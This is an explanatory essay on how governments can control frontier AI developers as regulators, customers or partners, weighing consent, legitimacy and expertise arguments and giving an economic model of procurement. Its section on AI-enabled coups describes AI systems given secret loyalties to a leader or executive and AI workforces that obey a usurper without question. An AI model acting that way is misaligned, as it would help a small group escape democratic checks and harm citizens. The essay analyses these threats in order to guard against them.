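# Public and democratic control of powerful AI: government as regulator, customer and partner

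## Three ways a government can relate to an AI developer

A small number of private companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and governments deal with those companies in three main ways. A government can regulate a developer by setting binding rules, buy its products and set terms in a contract, or become a partner and share in the research, the computers or the ownership. Each relationship gives public officials some power over the technology. Much of the argument about public control of AI is about how much of that power reaches legislatures, courts and ordinary citizens.

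### Who builds frontier AI, and whom it affects

A frontier developer is a company or public body that trains AI models among the most capable of their time. Almost all are companies. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 95 notable models for 2025, including 87 from industry and one from academia. OpenAI accounted for 19, Google for 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba for 11. The United States produced 50 and China 30. The research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand, so the figures show a pattern rather than a complete count. The number of models a developer releases is also a poor guide to its power. Anthropic, a leading developer that makes the Claude models, had only seven entries, yet its stock market listing in November 2026 valued it at $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

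Outsiders know less about these systems than they once did. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the size of several of their largest models or of the data used to train them.

AI companies' decisions affect people who never chose to use their products. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. According to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a Japanese newsletter, the companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, said they posed no imminent threat to the general public, and did not disclose the methods or dates of discovery. Nobody has said publicly which cryptography is weak. Anyone who uses the internet has a stake in how the companies and officials handle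 the weaknesses.

The companies' ambitions raise the stakes further. OpenAI aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Transformative AI is a related term for AI capable enough to change the economy, government or security on the scale of an industrial revolution, even if it doesn't match people at everything.

### One release decision, three roles

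The three roles are easiest to compare by looking at how a government might influence one decision, the release of a new model. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the Trump administration had approved. The administration, which was vetting new models for cybersecurity risks, had requested the limit. The general public got GPT-5.6 on 9 July, according to *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

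A government acts as a regulator when it sets binding rules and penalizes developers that break them. Before releasing a model, a developer must run the required tests, report the results and perhaps wait for approval. If it releases the model without doing so, it faces a fine, an order to withdraw the model or a lawsuit. The rules cover every developer within the government's jurisdiction, including those that want nothing from the state. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were before the US Congress in December 2026, none of them enacted. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended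 actions that their models take against third parties.

A government that is a customer buys AI and influences the developer through contract terms and the threat to buy elsewhere. It can ask for early access to a new model, tests on its own data, or permission to use the model in ways the developer forbids to others. It has no formal say in whether the developer sells the same model to everyone else. The strength of its threat to leave depends on the size of the order and how many other sellers could fill it. Stanford HAI puts US public spending on AI contracts and grants at about $20.4 billion for 2013–2024, against $285.9 billion of US private investment in 2025 alone. Investment is not revenue, but the gap suggests that federal spending alone would rarely determine when a model is released. Losing a government's business can still harm a company beyond the lost sale. The Cato Institute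 (2026), a libertarian think tank, notes that procurement decisions can affect a firm's ability to compete, and cites the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon as a sign of how far such disputes can spread.

A partner is a government that shares development, resources or ownership with a developer, and it can take part in the release decision from the inside. Its engineers may work in a shared facility, its appointee may sit on the board, or it may vote its shares. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a far-reaching version, in which a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies would eventually conduct most of the largest training runs. Companies that stayed outside would face no ban, and could train smaller models or build on other developers' models. The paper lists two drawbacks: perhaps four frontier projects would shrink to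 perhaps one, and the joint project would be more bureaucratic than a market. A government with only a few non-voting shares is also a partner, but it would have no vote on the release.

The GPT-5.6 episode fits none of the three roles neatly. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed that month, sets up a voluntary review of new models but stops short of formal licensing. OpenAI still held its model back when officials asked, two weeks after the Commerce Department had in effect banned Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity model. When developers need official approval to release a model although no law requires it, the practice is called de facto licensing. To the developer it feels much like regulation, but there is no published standard to meet or contest.

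### Ownership, control and democratic control

Arguments about "nationalising" AI often treat ownership and control as the same thing. In *The Separation of Ownership and Control* (1931), the economist Gardiner Means defined ownership as having interests in an enterprise and control as having powers over it. In his example, a child who inherits a business owns it, but a guardian runs it. He observed that in a modern corporation, different groups of people hold the interests and the powers.

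In AI, a government could hold a tenth of a company's shares and collect dividends without influencing any release. It could also own nothing and still decide which customers get a model, as the US government briefly did with GPT-5.6. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the contest has already moved from ownership to authority over model releases. On this account, China has less need to seize its AI companies because it can steer them through security reviews, model registration, procurement and the allocation of computing power.

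In soft nationalization, the state gains more control over private developers without taking ownership of them. *Soft Nationalization*, a forum essay, argues that the usual picture of state control, a new Manhattan Project, does not suit an industry with more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants. That seems right for the United States in 2026, though a takeover after a crisis is still possible.

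Government control of AI is democratic only if citizens, directly or through elected and legally bound institutions, can set and change the rules. A ministry that answers to no parliament may control AI very tightly without giving citizens any say. Even in a democracy, officials can act faster than the legislature or without its knowledge. Executive Order 14409, for example, leaves the definition of the models it covers to a classified testing process, so voters cannot readily tell which models are covered. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) recommends that companies give government bodies targeted information about the systems they use internally, but give the general public minimal or only high-level information, partly to avoid speeding up the race between developers. If a government followed that advice, officials would gain power, and most citizens would have to trust them to use it well.

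Companies also use the word "democratic" in other senses. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) identifies four meanings: wider use of AI, wider participation in building it, wider distribution of its profits, and wider influence over decisions about it. Only the last is democratic control, and it can conflict with the others. If the public prefers to restrict a dangerous model, respecting that preference means fewer people can use it. The paper gives the example of a drug discovery tool that would directly help a fairly small circle of researchers but that others could use to find new toxins. OpenAI accepts the principle of democratic control in *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework*, which holds that society should decide how to manage frontier risks through representative government, and that private companies should not decide alone.

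The timing of public control also matters. The public could have a say in deployment, which covers who may use a finished model and for what, or earlier, in development, which covers what to train, with how much computing power and which safeguards, and whether to train it at all. Most of the powers described so far take effect at release, and much can happen before then. The cryptographic weaknesses, for example, came to light in unreleased models. FORSMILE also notes OpenAI's statement that it halted the training and evaluation of its most capable model in September 2026, a decision that a rule about release would not cover. Of the three bills in Congress, the SAFE AI Act would intervene earliest. It would require tests before a company uses a model internally and let officials limit how fast a developer's models gain in capability.

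### Four questions for any arrangement

Any arrangement between a government and a developer determines, explicitly or not, who decides, who can inspect, who can refuse or stop a use, and who is accountable for harm.

The last question concerns accountability. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and it must be possible for the actor to face consequences, even if none follow. Publishing information is therefore not enough, because publication does not ensure that any particular body will examine it. Control is broader than accountability. An official who orders a company to withdraw a model exercises control, but the order makes nobody accountable unless someone must then justify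 it.

Six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026 and to aim for an independent board committee to review compliance by the end of January. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Bovens allows that an actor can voluntarily take on a duty to explain itself, and he counts bad publicity as a consequence. So the audits could make each company accountable, but mainly to its own board. They would make it accountable to the public only if the findings reached someone outside the company who could act on them.

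Responsibility for harm is also hard to assign when a decision passes through many people, because outsiders struggle to work out who contributed what. Bovens discusses this as the problem of many hands. For example, one developer trains a model, a cloud company hosts it, officials review it, and an agency uses it on somebody's benefit claim. A court can avoid tracing each person's part by holding a whole organisation liable, but when several organisations are involved, it must still choose among them.

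The table sets out the formal powers that usually go with each role. Actual influence may be larger or smaller.

| | Regulator | Customer | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on release? | The developer, within the law; officials, where the law requires approval | The developer; the government decides only what it buys | The joint project or the board, according to votes and agreements |
| Who can inspect? | Officials or approved auditors, as far as the law allows | The buyer, as far as the contract allows | Government staff in shared facilities, or directors; a small shareholder sees little |
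| Who can refuse or stop a use? | The regulator, by an order that a court can review | The buyer, for its own use; the seller, where the contract reserves a right to refuse | Whoever holds a majority or a veto |
| Who answers for harm? | The developer, to the regulator and the courts | The agency, to courts and legislators; the seller, to the agency under the contract | Government and company both, in shares that the agreement may leave unclear |

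The table doesn't list citizens, but they influence the government in all three roles through elections, lawsuits and the legislature's power over the officials involved. Their influence is weakest where a contract or shareholders' agreement is kept secret.

### When one government holds several roles

Governments seldom keep to one role. During 2026 the US government vetted models before release and bought them for military and intelligence work, and its president proposed public shareholdings in leading developers. In September the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

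These roles can conflict. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* warns that a state with shares in an AI company may investigate it less aggressively, and that companies might give up some equity to avoid harsher treatment later. This could lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The article suggests firewalls between the parts of government that own, buy and regulate. The Cato Institute goes further and would keep government out of ownership altogether. Conflicts can also arise when the government is a customer, because officials who can delay a company's release have considerable leverage when they negotiate the price or terms of a contract with that company, whether or not they mean to use it.

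However, a partner may see systems that a regulator with weak inspection powers would never hear about, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* recommends partnerships partly for that reason. A government that combines the roles may therefore learn more but become less independent. Whether that is worthwhile probably depends on how much a regulator could find out by itself.

Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions. Philosophical argument can show who ought to have a say, but not whether giving them one would work. Economic models predict what buyers, owners and regulators would do under stated assumptions. Historical precedents show what states have managed to do with other technologies, which may differ from AI in important ways. Compliance records, contract disputes and shareholdings show how governments have used their powers, though often in only one country and over a short time. Surveys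 measure what people want when a pollster asks, and deliberative experiments measure what a group wants after studying the question. Cases from welfare offices and hospitals can show who, if anyone, answered for an automated decision that went wrong.

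## Arguments for and against giving the public more say

Seger and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "democratising" AI, each with a different rationale. Wider use can bring services such as medical advice to people who struggle to get them. Wider participation in development draws on people whom a few similar engineering teams would overlook, and it lets outsiders look for flaws. Sharing profits limits inequality and helps people who lose their jobs. Wider influence over governance should bring decisions closer to the wishes of the people they affect.

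Seger and colleagues rank governance above spreading AI's use, development or profits, because somebody has to decide whether to spread them. The start-up Stability AI let anyone download and modify its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Its chief executive at the time, Emad Mostaque, objected to leaving such technology with a "centralised, unelected entity", but Stability AI was also unelected when it made that choice. Such choices can be hard to undo. Meta restricted the weights of its LLaMA model (the learned numbers that make it work) to approved researchers, but someone leaked them to the public within about a week.

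### Being affected by a decision

The simplest argument for public influence is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, and decisions about powerful AI affect almost everyone. *The Right to AI* (2025) makes this argument with examples from loans, political content and university admissions, where AI already influences what people get or see. It concludes that citizens must have a right to deliberate on how data is used, what objectives algorithms have and how people can seek redress.

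The first premise is too broad as it stands. *Who Should Decide?* (2024), a chapter on democratic theory, cites the philosopher Robert Nozick's example of rejected suitors, who may be deeply affected by someone's choice of spouse but don't get a vote on it. Job applicants don't get a vote on whom to hire either. Defenders of the premise reply that it applies only within the limits of individual and group rights. An AI company could then answer that releasing its own product is within its rights, and the defenders would have to show why it isn't.

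The chapter separates who should decide from how they should decide. Being affected by a decision matters more to how it should be made than to who should make it. Whoever decides should usually consider the interests of the people affected, even if they have no vote.

A narrower principle gives a say only to people who are subject to a decision, meaning that someone coerces them or commands them with authority. It covers some people affected by AI more clearly than others. A person whose benefit claim an agency rejects on an algorithm's advice is plainly subject to a decision. A chatbot user whose request the model refuses is subject to a private rule, which she may be able to escape by using another product. A translator who loses work to AI is badly affected, but nobody has commanded him to do anything.

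Both principles would also give many foreigners a say in American decisions. The chapter concludes that no general principle settles who should decide. It treats democracy as a family of institutions, which values such as equality, stability and respect for rights can justify in the right circumstances. For AI, this suggests that the public could have a strong claim to decide how much risk a release may carry, but no claim to set subscription prices.

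### Consent to risk

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether he should jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. AI companies, Häggström argues, have asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking. He reasons that nobody may impose a serious risk of death on others without their authorisation, and that the leading developers wrong the rest of us by imposing such a risk without it.

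It is unclear how small the risk of extinction would have to be before nobody needed to ask the public. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Häggström takes that figure seriously but does not treat it as decisive, because theorists still dispute calculations that multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from AI development as a whole, partly because AI might protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against accepting such a risk for each release. If each release carried a separate 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

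Medical consent doesn't work for a whole society. If every person had a veto, almost no large engineering project could proceed, but without one, some people bear risks they never accepted. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. In August 2025 he found neither condition met. Collective consent is closer to authorisation by a fair procedure, and is weaker than a patient's consent because outvoted citizens and people in other countries still bear the risk.

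Most of the disagreement concerns the second premise. Häggström puts the current risk in double-digit percentages, which many people would dispute, and wants developers to prove that a model's risk is small before they deploy it. Aaronson's reasoning also weakens the case for any simple duty to wait, because if AI could prevent other disasters, a public that withholds its consent imposes a risk too.

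State ownership of powerful AI would not by itself mean that the public had consented to its risks. The Manhattan Project was a government project, but the public did not know it existed. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, three of its physicists examined whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable", and the project went ahead.

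### Power that nobody authorised

The philosopher Seth Lazar's objection to technology companies' power would apply even if AI were safe and its owners well-meaning. In *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024), he describes power over people as the ability to significantly affect their interests, options, beliefs or desires when they cannot do the same in return. He argues that such power conflicts with individual freedom, equal standing and a community's ability to govern itself, however it is used, and that AI gives a small number of company employees such power over millions of people. Good results may outweigh this conflict, but removing it also requires that the power follow proper procedures and belong to people with the authority to use it. Lazar thinks that technology companies lack that authority.

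Lazar's best example comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. Health authorities wanted phone apps that could identify people who had been near an infected person. The apps worked properly on most phones only with a Bluetooth protocol that Apple and Google had designed, and the two companies chose a decentralised version. This version protected privacy but could not support manual tracing by health workers. Lazar leaves open whether the companies struck the right balance. He objects that they made the choice for everyone, when it belonged to the public health authorities of democratic countries.

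Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, reach a similar conclusion from the political theorist Iris Marion Young's account of domination, in which one group dominates another when it can set the conditions of the other's actions and the other can't do the same in return. Public bodies can also dominate citizens. Wielinga and Buijsman note that civil servants in Dutch municipalities often develop algorithms without a policy decision by elected politicians. Electing the government therefore doesn't give citizens much influence over those algorithms.

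Wielinga and Buijsman also cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2019), in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Explaining the algorithm did not make participants think it fairer, but letting them discuss and change the division did, even though 80% of the groups left it as it was. Wielinga and Buijsman take this as evidence that people value being heard, but they admit that the participants may instead have tried the alternatives and found that the algorithm had already done well.

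Defenders of the companies can reply that customers are free to leave. This reply has some merit. Lazar measures power partly by its degree and scope, and a chatbot developer with several close rivals has less of it than the owner of a search engine that nearly everybody uses. However, customers who switch companies only become subject to another company's rules. The freedom to leave also doesn't help people who never used the product, such as a job applicant rejected by an employer's screening software.

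A company doesn't gain the authority to make rules by publishing them. Abiri (2026) makes this point in *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* about Anthropic, which publishes the principles it uses to train its Claude models and has experimented with public input into such principles. He considers the effort serious but wants public institutions to hold the authority, perhaps with citizens helping to draft the documents that govern training. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) applies a different standard, under which power is legitimate when its audience recognises it as rightful. A popular company could meet that standard without meeting Abiri's. Such recognition may explain why people accept a company's rules, but it doesn't show that the company had the right to make them.

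The public can have more say over algorithmic power without abolishing it. Lazar's lecture *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) defends such power when it is used for justified ends, under legitimate procedures, by people with the authority to use it.

### Missing knowledge and a fair share

Wider participation might also produce better decisions, because people who are affected by an AI system know things its developers don't. A welfare claimant may know, for instance, that a form forces people with irregular work to give misleading answers.

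This is a good argument for listening, but a company can listen without giving up any control. Wielinga and Buijsman add that anyone who values participation only for its results must drop it whenever experts do better alone. The argument for control also needs the premise that decision makers will ignore inconvenient knowledge unless somebody can make them act on it. Lazar gives some support for this premise, writing that Meta's own researchers had long recognised that ranking posts by engagement had harmful effects on society. If they were right, the company knew about the harm but didn't have enough reason to act on it.

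The fair-share argument holds that the public deserves part of the gains from generative AI because it helped create the technology. Companies train generative AI on text, images and code that people produced over centuries. Seger and colleagues include this argument among the reasons for distributing profits. One mechanism they discuss is the Windfall Clause, which a company would adopt voluntarily and which would then bind it to donate a meaningful portion of its profits once they exceeded, for example, 1% of world economic output.

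The premises give little guidance on how to divide the money. Contributions to the training data differ enormously, many contributors are dead, and many others live outside the countries that could tax the companies. The argument also supports a claim to money more directly than a claim to control, since a company could pay everyone a dividend and still make every release decision alone. It still gives the public some claim to control, because someone must set the size of the share, and it would be odd to leave that entirely to the company that owes it.

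### Objections to wider participation

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues against involving more people in more decisions about AI. He raises five objections. First, AI does not by itself create a need for new democratic approval. Second, existing institutions already govern much of what AI does. Third, participation takes resources, which leads to injustice. Fourth, it is morally short-sighted and creates oversights of its own. Fifth, it is the wrong remedy for the injustices behind the demand for it, such as discriminatory algorithms. Himmelreich would make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic, rather than add new layers of participation or defend rule by companies.

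Wielinga and Buijsman answer several of these points. They argue that public participation is not redundant, because laws such as the European Union's AI Act leave many important choices open. A law requiring watermarks on AI-generated material, for example, would not mean that voters had agreed to let companies replace translators with AI. They accept that the people with the most at stake often have the least time and money to take part. They suggest paying participants, and asking them to help govern AI systems rather than design them, because design takes more unpaid expertise. They also expect participation to help reduce discrimination if the process represents the affected groups and acts on what those groups say.

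The reply on redundancy is weaker than it seems. Legislatures deliberately leave many matters to private choice, and a gap in one law may be a reason to pass a better law rather than to convene a new assembly. Himmelreich's case is persuasive against involving the public in every design decision, but much weaker where no public body has clear authority, as with the release of a frontier model in a country with no law on the subject.

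**Expertise.** One argument against giving the public more say is that good decisions about frontier AI require technical knowledge that most people lack, so experts should make them. Few voters can judge, for example, whether a model could help someone design a pathogen. But being able to estimate a risk doesn't give experts the authority to decide whether others should bear it. Aaronson's training gives him no more right than a bus driver has to set the acceptable risk at 2% for everybody. The public could set the acceptable level and leave specialists to test whether a model meets it. Minipublics, groups of citizens who study a question before reporting on it, are one way to inform the public's judgement. These roles are hard to separate completely, because engineers often have to pick something measurable to stand in for what people value, and that technical choice can settle much of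 the moral question.

**Slowness.** AI companies release models every few months, while a legislature can take years to pass a law, so a public process might hold up useful products or regulate models that nobody uses any more. A legislature can avoid some of this by setting the standard in advance and delegating individual cases to an agency. It must then decide whether a developer may release a model when the agency is late. Allowing the release reduces an underfunded agency's influence, but making the developer wait lets that agency stall a harmless product. The public also sometimes wants delay, especially if it accepts the argument from consent.

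**A majority may choose rules that disregard minorities.** The writer Andy Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, contrasts a pluralistic democracy, which protects people with different ideas of the good life from one another, with a "homogenizing" one, which looks for the majority's true values and pushes everyone to conform to them. A homogenizing approach might train every AI model to give the majority's answers on religion, while a pluralistic one would set limits on serious harm and leave such questions to users. Wielinga and Buijsman agree that majority voting is not enough. If an elected government orders discriminatory policing software, the people it targets still have a legitimate complaint.

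Foreigners are harder to protect, because they can't vote and often have no access to the courts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that a joint project of several democratically accountable governments would raise fewer worries about legitimacy than a corporate one. Such a project would still leave out most of humanity, but so does a company's board, so that exclusion is a better argument for international agreements than for private control.

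In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) classify eight common sceptical arguments about democratising AI as misconceptions, but they accept that it may have drawbacks.

### When the state is the danger

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the most serious reason to doubt the assumption, made in the arguments so far, that government acts for the public. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattack. Forethought, the research organisation that published the report, lists three ways such AI could help a small group seize power, even in an established democracy. Leaders could build an AI workforce loyal only to them, someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect, or a few people could keep the most dangerous capabilities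 to themselves.

A president who wants to stay in office illegally needs soldiers and officials to carry out his orders, and enough refusals can stop him. If AI systems did that work and obeyed him without question, there would be fewer people to refuse. A government that controlled the country's only frontier project would be especially well placed to stay in power this way. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants AI under state control for democracy's sake, and a much graver one than regulatory capture, because an elected leader could use the powers voters gave him to make sure they never vote him out.

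One response is to keep several independent AI companies, which should restrain a government better than a single project would. A leader who plans to abuse AI needs someone to supply it, and independent companies can refuse, while a merged or state-owned project probably couldn't. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. They also recommend stronger government oversight of frontier projects, audits for secret loyalties and shared access to the strongest systems.

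Having more AI suppliers helps against some threats but can make others worse. If one company has secretly made its model loyal to its chief executive, a government that also uses other companies' models has a better chance of noticing and carrying on without it. But a president who wants help with a coup needs only one willing supplier, and each extra company gives him another to try. Refusal restrains him only if every capable company refuses, or if other companies' models would help people resist him. Companies also need to be able to survive refusing, which is hard if the government is a major customer or can block their releases. Shared access looks more promising as a check on a government, provided that legislators, courts and outside experts are among those who get it.

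Companies are themselves a danger. Forethought lists the leaders of frontier AI projects, along with heads of state and military officials, among the people most likely to plot to seize power. A chief executive could keep the best model for a small circle, or sell the armed forces systems that secretly obeyed him. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* adds that companies are less secure than states and lack adequate safeguards against misuse. In *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, the security expert Bruce Schneier worries that AI controlled by companies will mostly serve their interests. He proposes a publicly run alternative that would compete with private AI, not replace it, and stronger democratic institutions to govern both.

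Heads of state already command armies, so they would need fewer steps to seize power than a company would. But in a working democracy they also face courts, elections and a legislature, and no company's chief executive faces equivalent checks. These hypothetical scenarios do not establish whether governments or companies pose the greater danger, but they are a strong argument against any plan that gives one small group, public or private, control of the strongest AI.

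### Rival claims about democratic control in 2026

In 2026, people on different sides of American disputes appealed to democracy for opposite purposes. On 27 August a federal court set aside the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, which lets an agency exclude a supplier on security grounds. Joel Thayer criticised the decision the next day in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. He argues that people accountable to voters should set the terms of war, and that a supplier which restricts lawful uses of an essential system holds a "private veto" over those terms. He concludes that the Pentagon must be able to demand that such suppliers give up the restriction.

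The first premise is hard to dispute, since few people would want a software company to choose military targets. But refusing to supply a product for some purpose is different from controlling the military, and Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business. His case is strongest when the armed forces already depend on a system and cannot replace it quickly. Even then, it supports choosing another supplier more clearly than it supports declaring the first one a security risk. Much also depends on who decides what is "lawful". Where Congress has not legislated on a new use of AI, the executive's own lawyers may decide, and voters can hardly hold officials to account for uses that remain secret. Thayer does concede that invoking "national security" cannot end judicial review.

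The opposing claim is that democratic control means control through statutes, courts and Congress, which an elected president's discretion cannot replace. On this view, officials exercise democratic authority only within rules that a legislature made and courts can enforce. An informal decision to hold back a model follows no such rules, so it is not democratic control, even when an elected president is behind it. Lazar's standards for the use of power support this view, since they require treating like cases alike, giving reasons, and allowing people to contest a decision.

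Turner Loesel of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues against giving officials discretion over the release of AI models. His *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* responded in May 2026 to reports that the White House might review models before release. Loesel warned that a government able to delay a company's revenue can extract concessions from it. He argued that officials might begin by asking for safeguards against cyberweapons and end by asking why a model disagrees with federal policy. He points to China, where the government began registering algorithms in 2022 and added security assessments for public generative AI in 2023. Regulators later withheld approval until models satisfied them on ideology as well as safety.

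However, Loesel does not ask for a statute. He prefers voluntary testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The review system under which OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 a month later was also voluntary, so the lack of a licensing law did not prevent the kind of leverage he feared. No law defined or limited that leverage. A statute could do so, although Congress might write a vague one that gave officials the same freedom with firmer legal backing.

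The two claims are compatible in principle, because Congress could decide which military uses of AI are acceptable and suppliers could then have no say in them. The claims conflict when Congress has not acted. Thayer's side would let officials do whatever the law does not forbid, while the other side wants them to have explicit authority first. Until Congress acts, an unelected supplier's refusal may be one of the few remaining checks.

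In its blueprint *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI endorses representative government and says that no single lab, company or special interest group should control the pace of AI innovation. The company proposes that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release, and that the law require this once the centre has enough staff and expertise. Yet CAISI could only recommend safeguards, not approve or block a release. The developer would make that decision, though it would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Federal law would also override state laws on the same frontier risks.

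Congress could freely choose such a system and later replace it, so this isn't a contradiction. Still, it gives representatives less power than the company's language suggests. The public would learn more about each release, but no official could stop it. State legislatures, which are also elected, would lose a power that some have already used. OpenAI has an obvious commercial interest in both limits. That doesn't refute its proposal, but readers can learn little from its general statement of support for democracy without knowing who could say no to the company.

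### Where argument needs evidence

Several of these disputes depend on facts. A release needs collective consent only if it is dangerous enough, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that danger. Whether Himmelreich is right about participation depends partly on who takes part, what it costs and whether officials act on what they hear. Independent companies restrain a government only if they keep refusing even when they lose money by it. A law can keep up with AI only if an agency can test a model well in the weeks before its release.

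Some disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. For example, people could disagree about whether an unelected company should make decisions about AI even if it consistently made better ones than a legislature. Wielinga and Buijsman hold that a fair procedure can sometimes outweigh the best outcome. Lazar allows that enough good might override the objection to unauthorised power. None of them says how much better the outcomes would need to be to justify unfair or unauthorised decision-making, and reasonable people could give very different answers.

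## What economic models predict about buying, regulating and owning

Economists who study public services mostly ask what a contractor, an official or a company would do under a given arrangement, and how much society would gain or lose, rather than who has the right to decide. Their models often rely on assumptions that AI makes less plausible: that the government wants what is best for society, that suppliers compete, that people can see harm when it happens, or that society can undo its mistakes.

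### Buying a service or producing it in-house

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) presents a well-known model of this choice. It concerns incomplete contracts, which cannot specify every relevant action in advance. If a government could write down everything it wanted, a contractor and a public employee would deliver the same service. Ownership matters because whoever owns the facility decides what happens in situations the contract does not cover.

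The person running the service can make two kinds of effort. Effort e cuts costs by c(e) but harms quality by b(e). Effort i improves quality by β(i), after subtracting what the improvement costs. Each unit of effort itself costs one unit of money, so society's net gain is c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i. This is largest when the last unit of each effort brings in exactly what it costs, which gives c′ − b′ = 1 and β′ = 1. (The prime marks the gain or loss from a little more effort.)

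A contractor can cut costs without asking anyone, and he keeps the savings while the public bears the loss of quality. He therefore cuts costs too much, setting c′ = 1. To be paid for improving quality, he has to negotiate with the government, and the model assumes that they split the gain equally. He therefore improves quality too little, setting β′/2 = 1.

A public employee needs permission for both kinds of change. The government can also hire someone else to carry out part of his idea. It cannot realise a fraction λ without him, and he gets half of that fraction, so he sets (λ/2)(c′ − b′) = 1 and (λ/2)β′ = 1. He takes the damage to quality into account, but he has little reason to work hard on either kind of change.

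An invented example shows how the two compare. Suppose an agency wants an AI system to process benefit claims, with c = 8√e, b = 6√e, β = 8√i and λ = 0.5. Each dollar saved then reduces quality by 75 cents' worth.

- **Contractor.** He sets 4/√e = 1, so e = 16. This saves 32, destroys 24 of quality and costs 16 in effort, for a net loss of 8. He then sets 2/√i = 1, so i = 4, which brings in 16 and costs 4. The total is −8 + 12 = 4.
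- **Official.** He keeps a quarter of any net gain. He sets ¼ × 1/√e = 1, so e = 1/16, which is worth about 0.4. He sets ¼ × 4/√i = 1, so i = 1, which is worth 7. The total is about 7.4.
- **Best possible.** With e = 1 and i = 16, the total is 1 + 16 = 17.

Now suppose cost cutting does less harm, with b = 2√e, or 25 cents for every dollar saved. The contractor behaves as before, because he ignores b, but the result is much better.

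| Net value to society | Contractor | Official | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful cost cutting (b = 6√e) | −8 + 12 = 4 | 0.4 + 7 = 7.4 | 1 + 16 = 17 |
| Milder cost cutting (b = 2√e) | 8 + 12 = 20 | 3.9 + 7 = 10.9 | 9 + 16 = 25 |

With these numbers the ranking flips when a dollar saved destroys about 63 cents of quality. The threshold also depends on how well the public service rewards initiative. If λ were 1, the official would produce 12.75 in the first case and 18.75 in the second, which is close to the contractor's 20. (Hart and colleagues assume that damage to quality grows at least in proportion to effort. Square roots grow more slowly, but the same steps still find the best choices here.)

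For AI services, much therefore depends on whether the buyer can specify and test the quality it cares about. An agency that buys transcription software can check a sample of transcripts, so a supplier has little room to save money at the agency's expense. Quality is harder to specify for a system that decides benefit claims. The contract can require a minimum accuracy on a test set, but the supplier might still save money by using a smaller model that handles unusual cases badly, or by giving staff less time to check its output. Paying suppliers out of savings, as Medicare does with some AI vendors, gives them the same incentive to cut the agency's own spending.

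Hart and colleagues mainly apply their model to prisons, where the evidence is suggestive but thin. The company ESMOR won a contract to run an immigration detention centre in New Jersey partly by assuming low wages. The contract specified types of worker, but ESMOR could still hire people who had guarded goods in warehouses. It also violated the contract's training requirements, and there was a riot at the centre in June 1995. In Tennessee, a private prison reported 214 injuries over 15 months, while two comparable state prisons reported 21 and 51. However, the prisons may have counted injuries differently, and the state rated all three highly.

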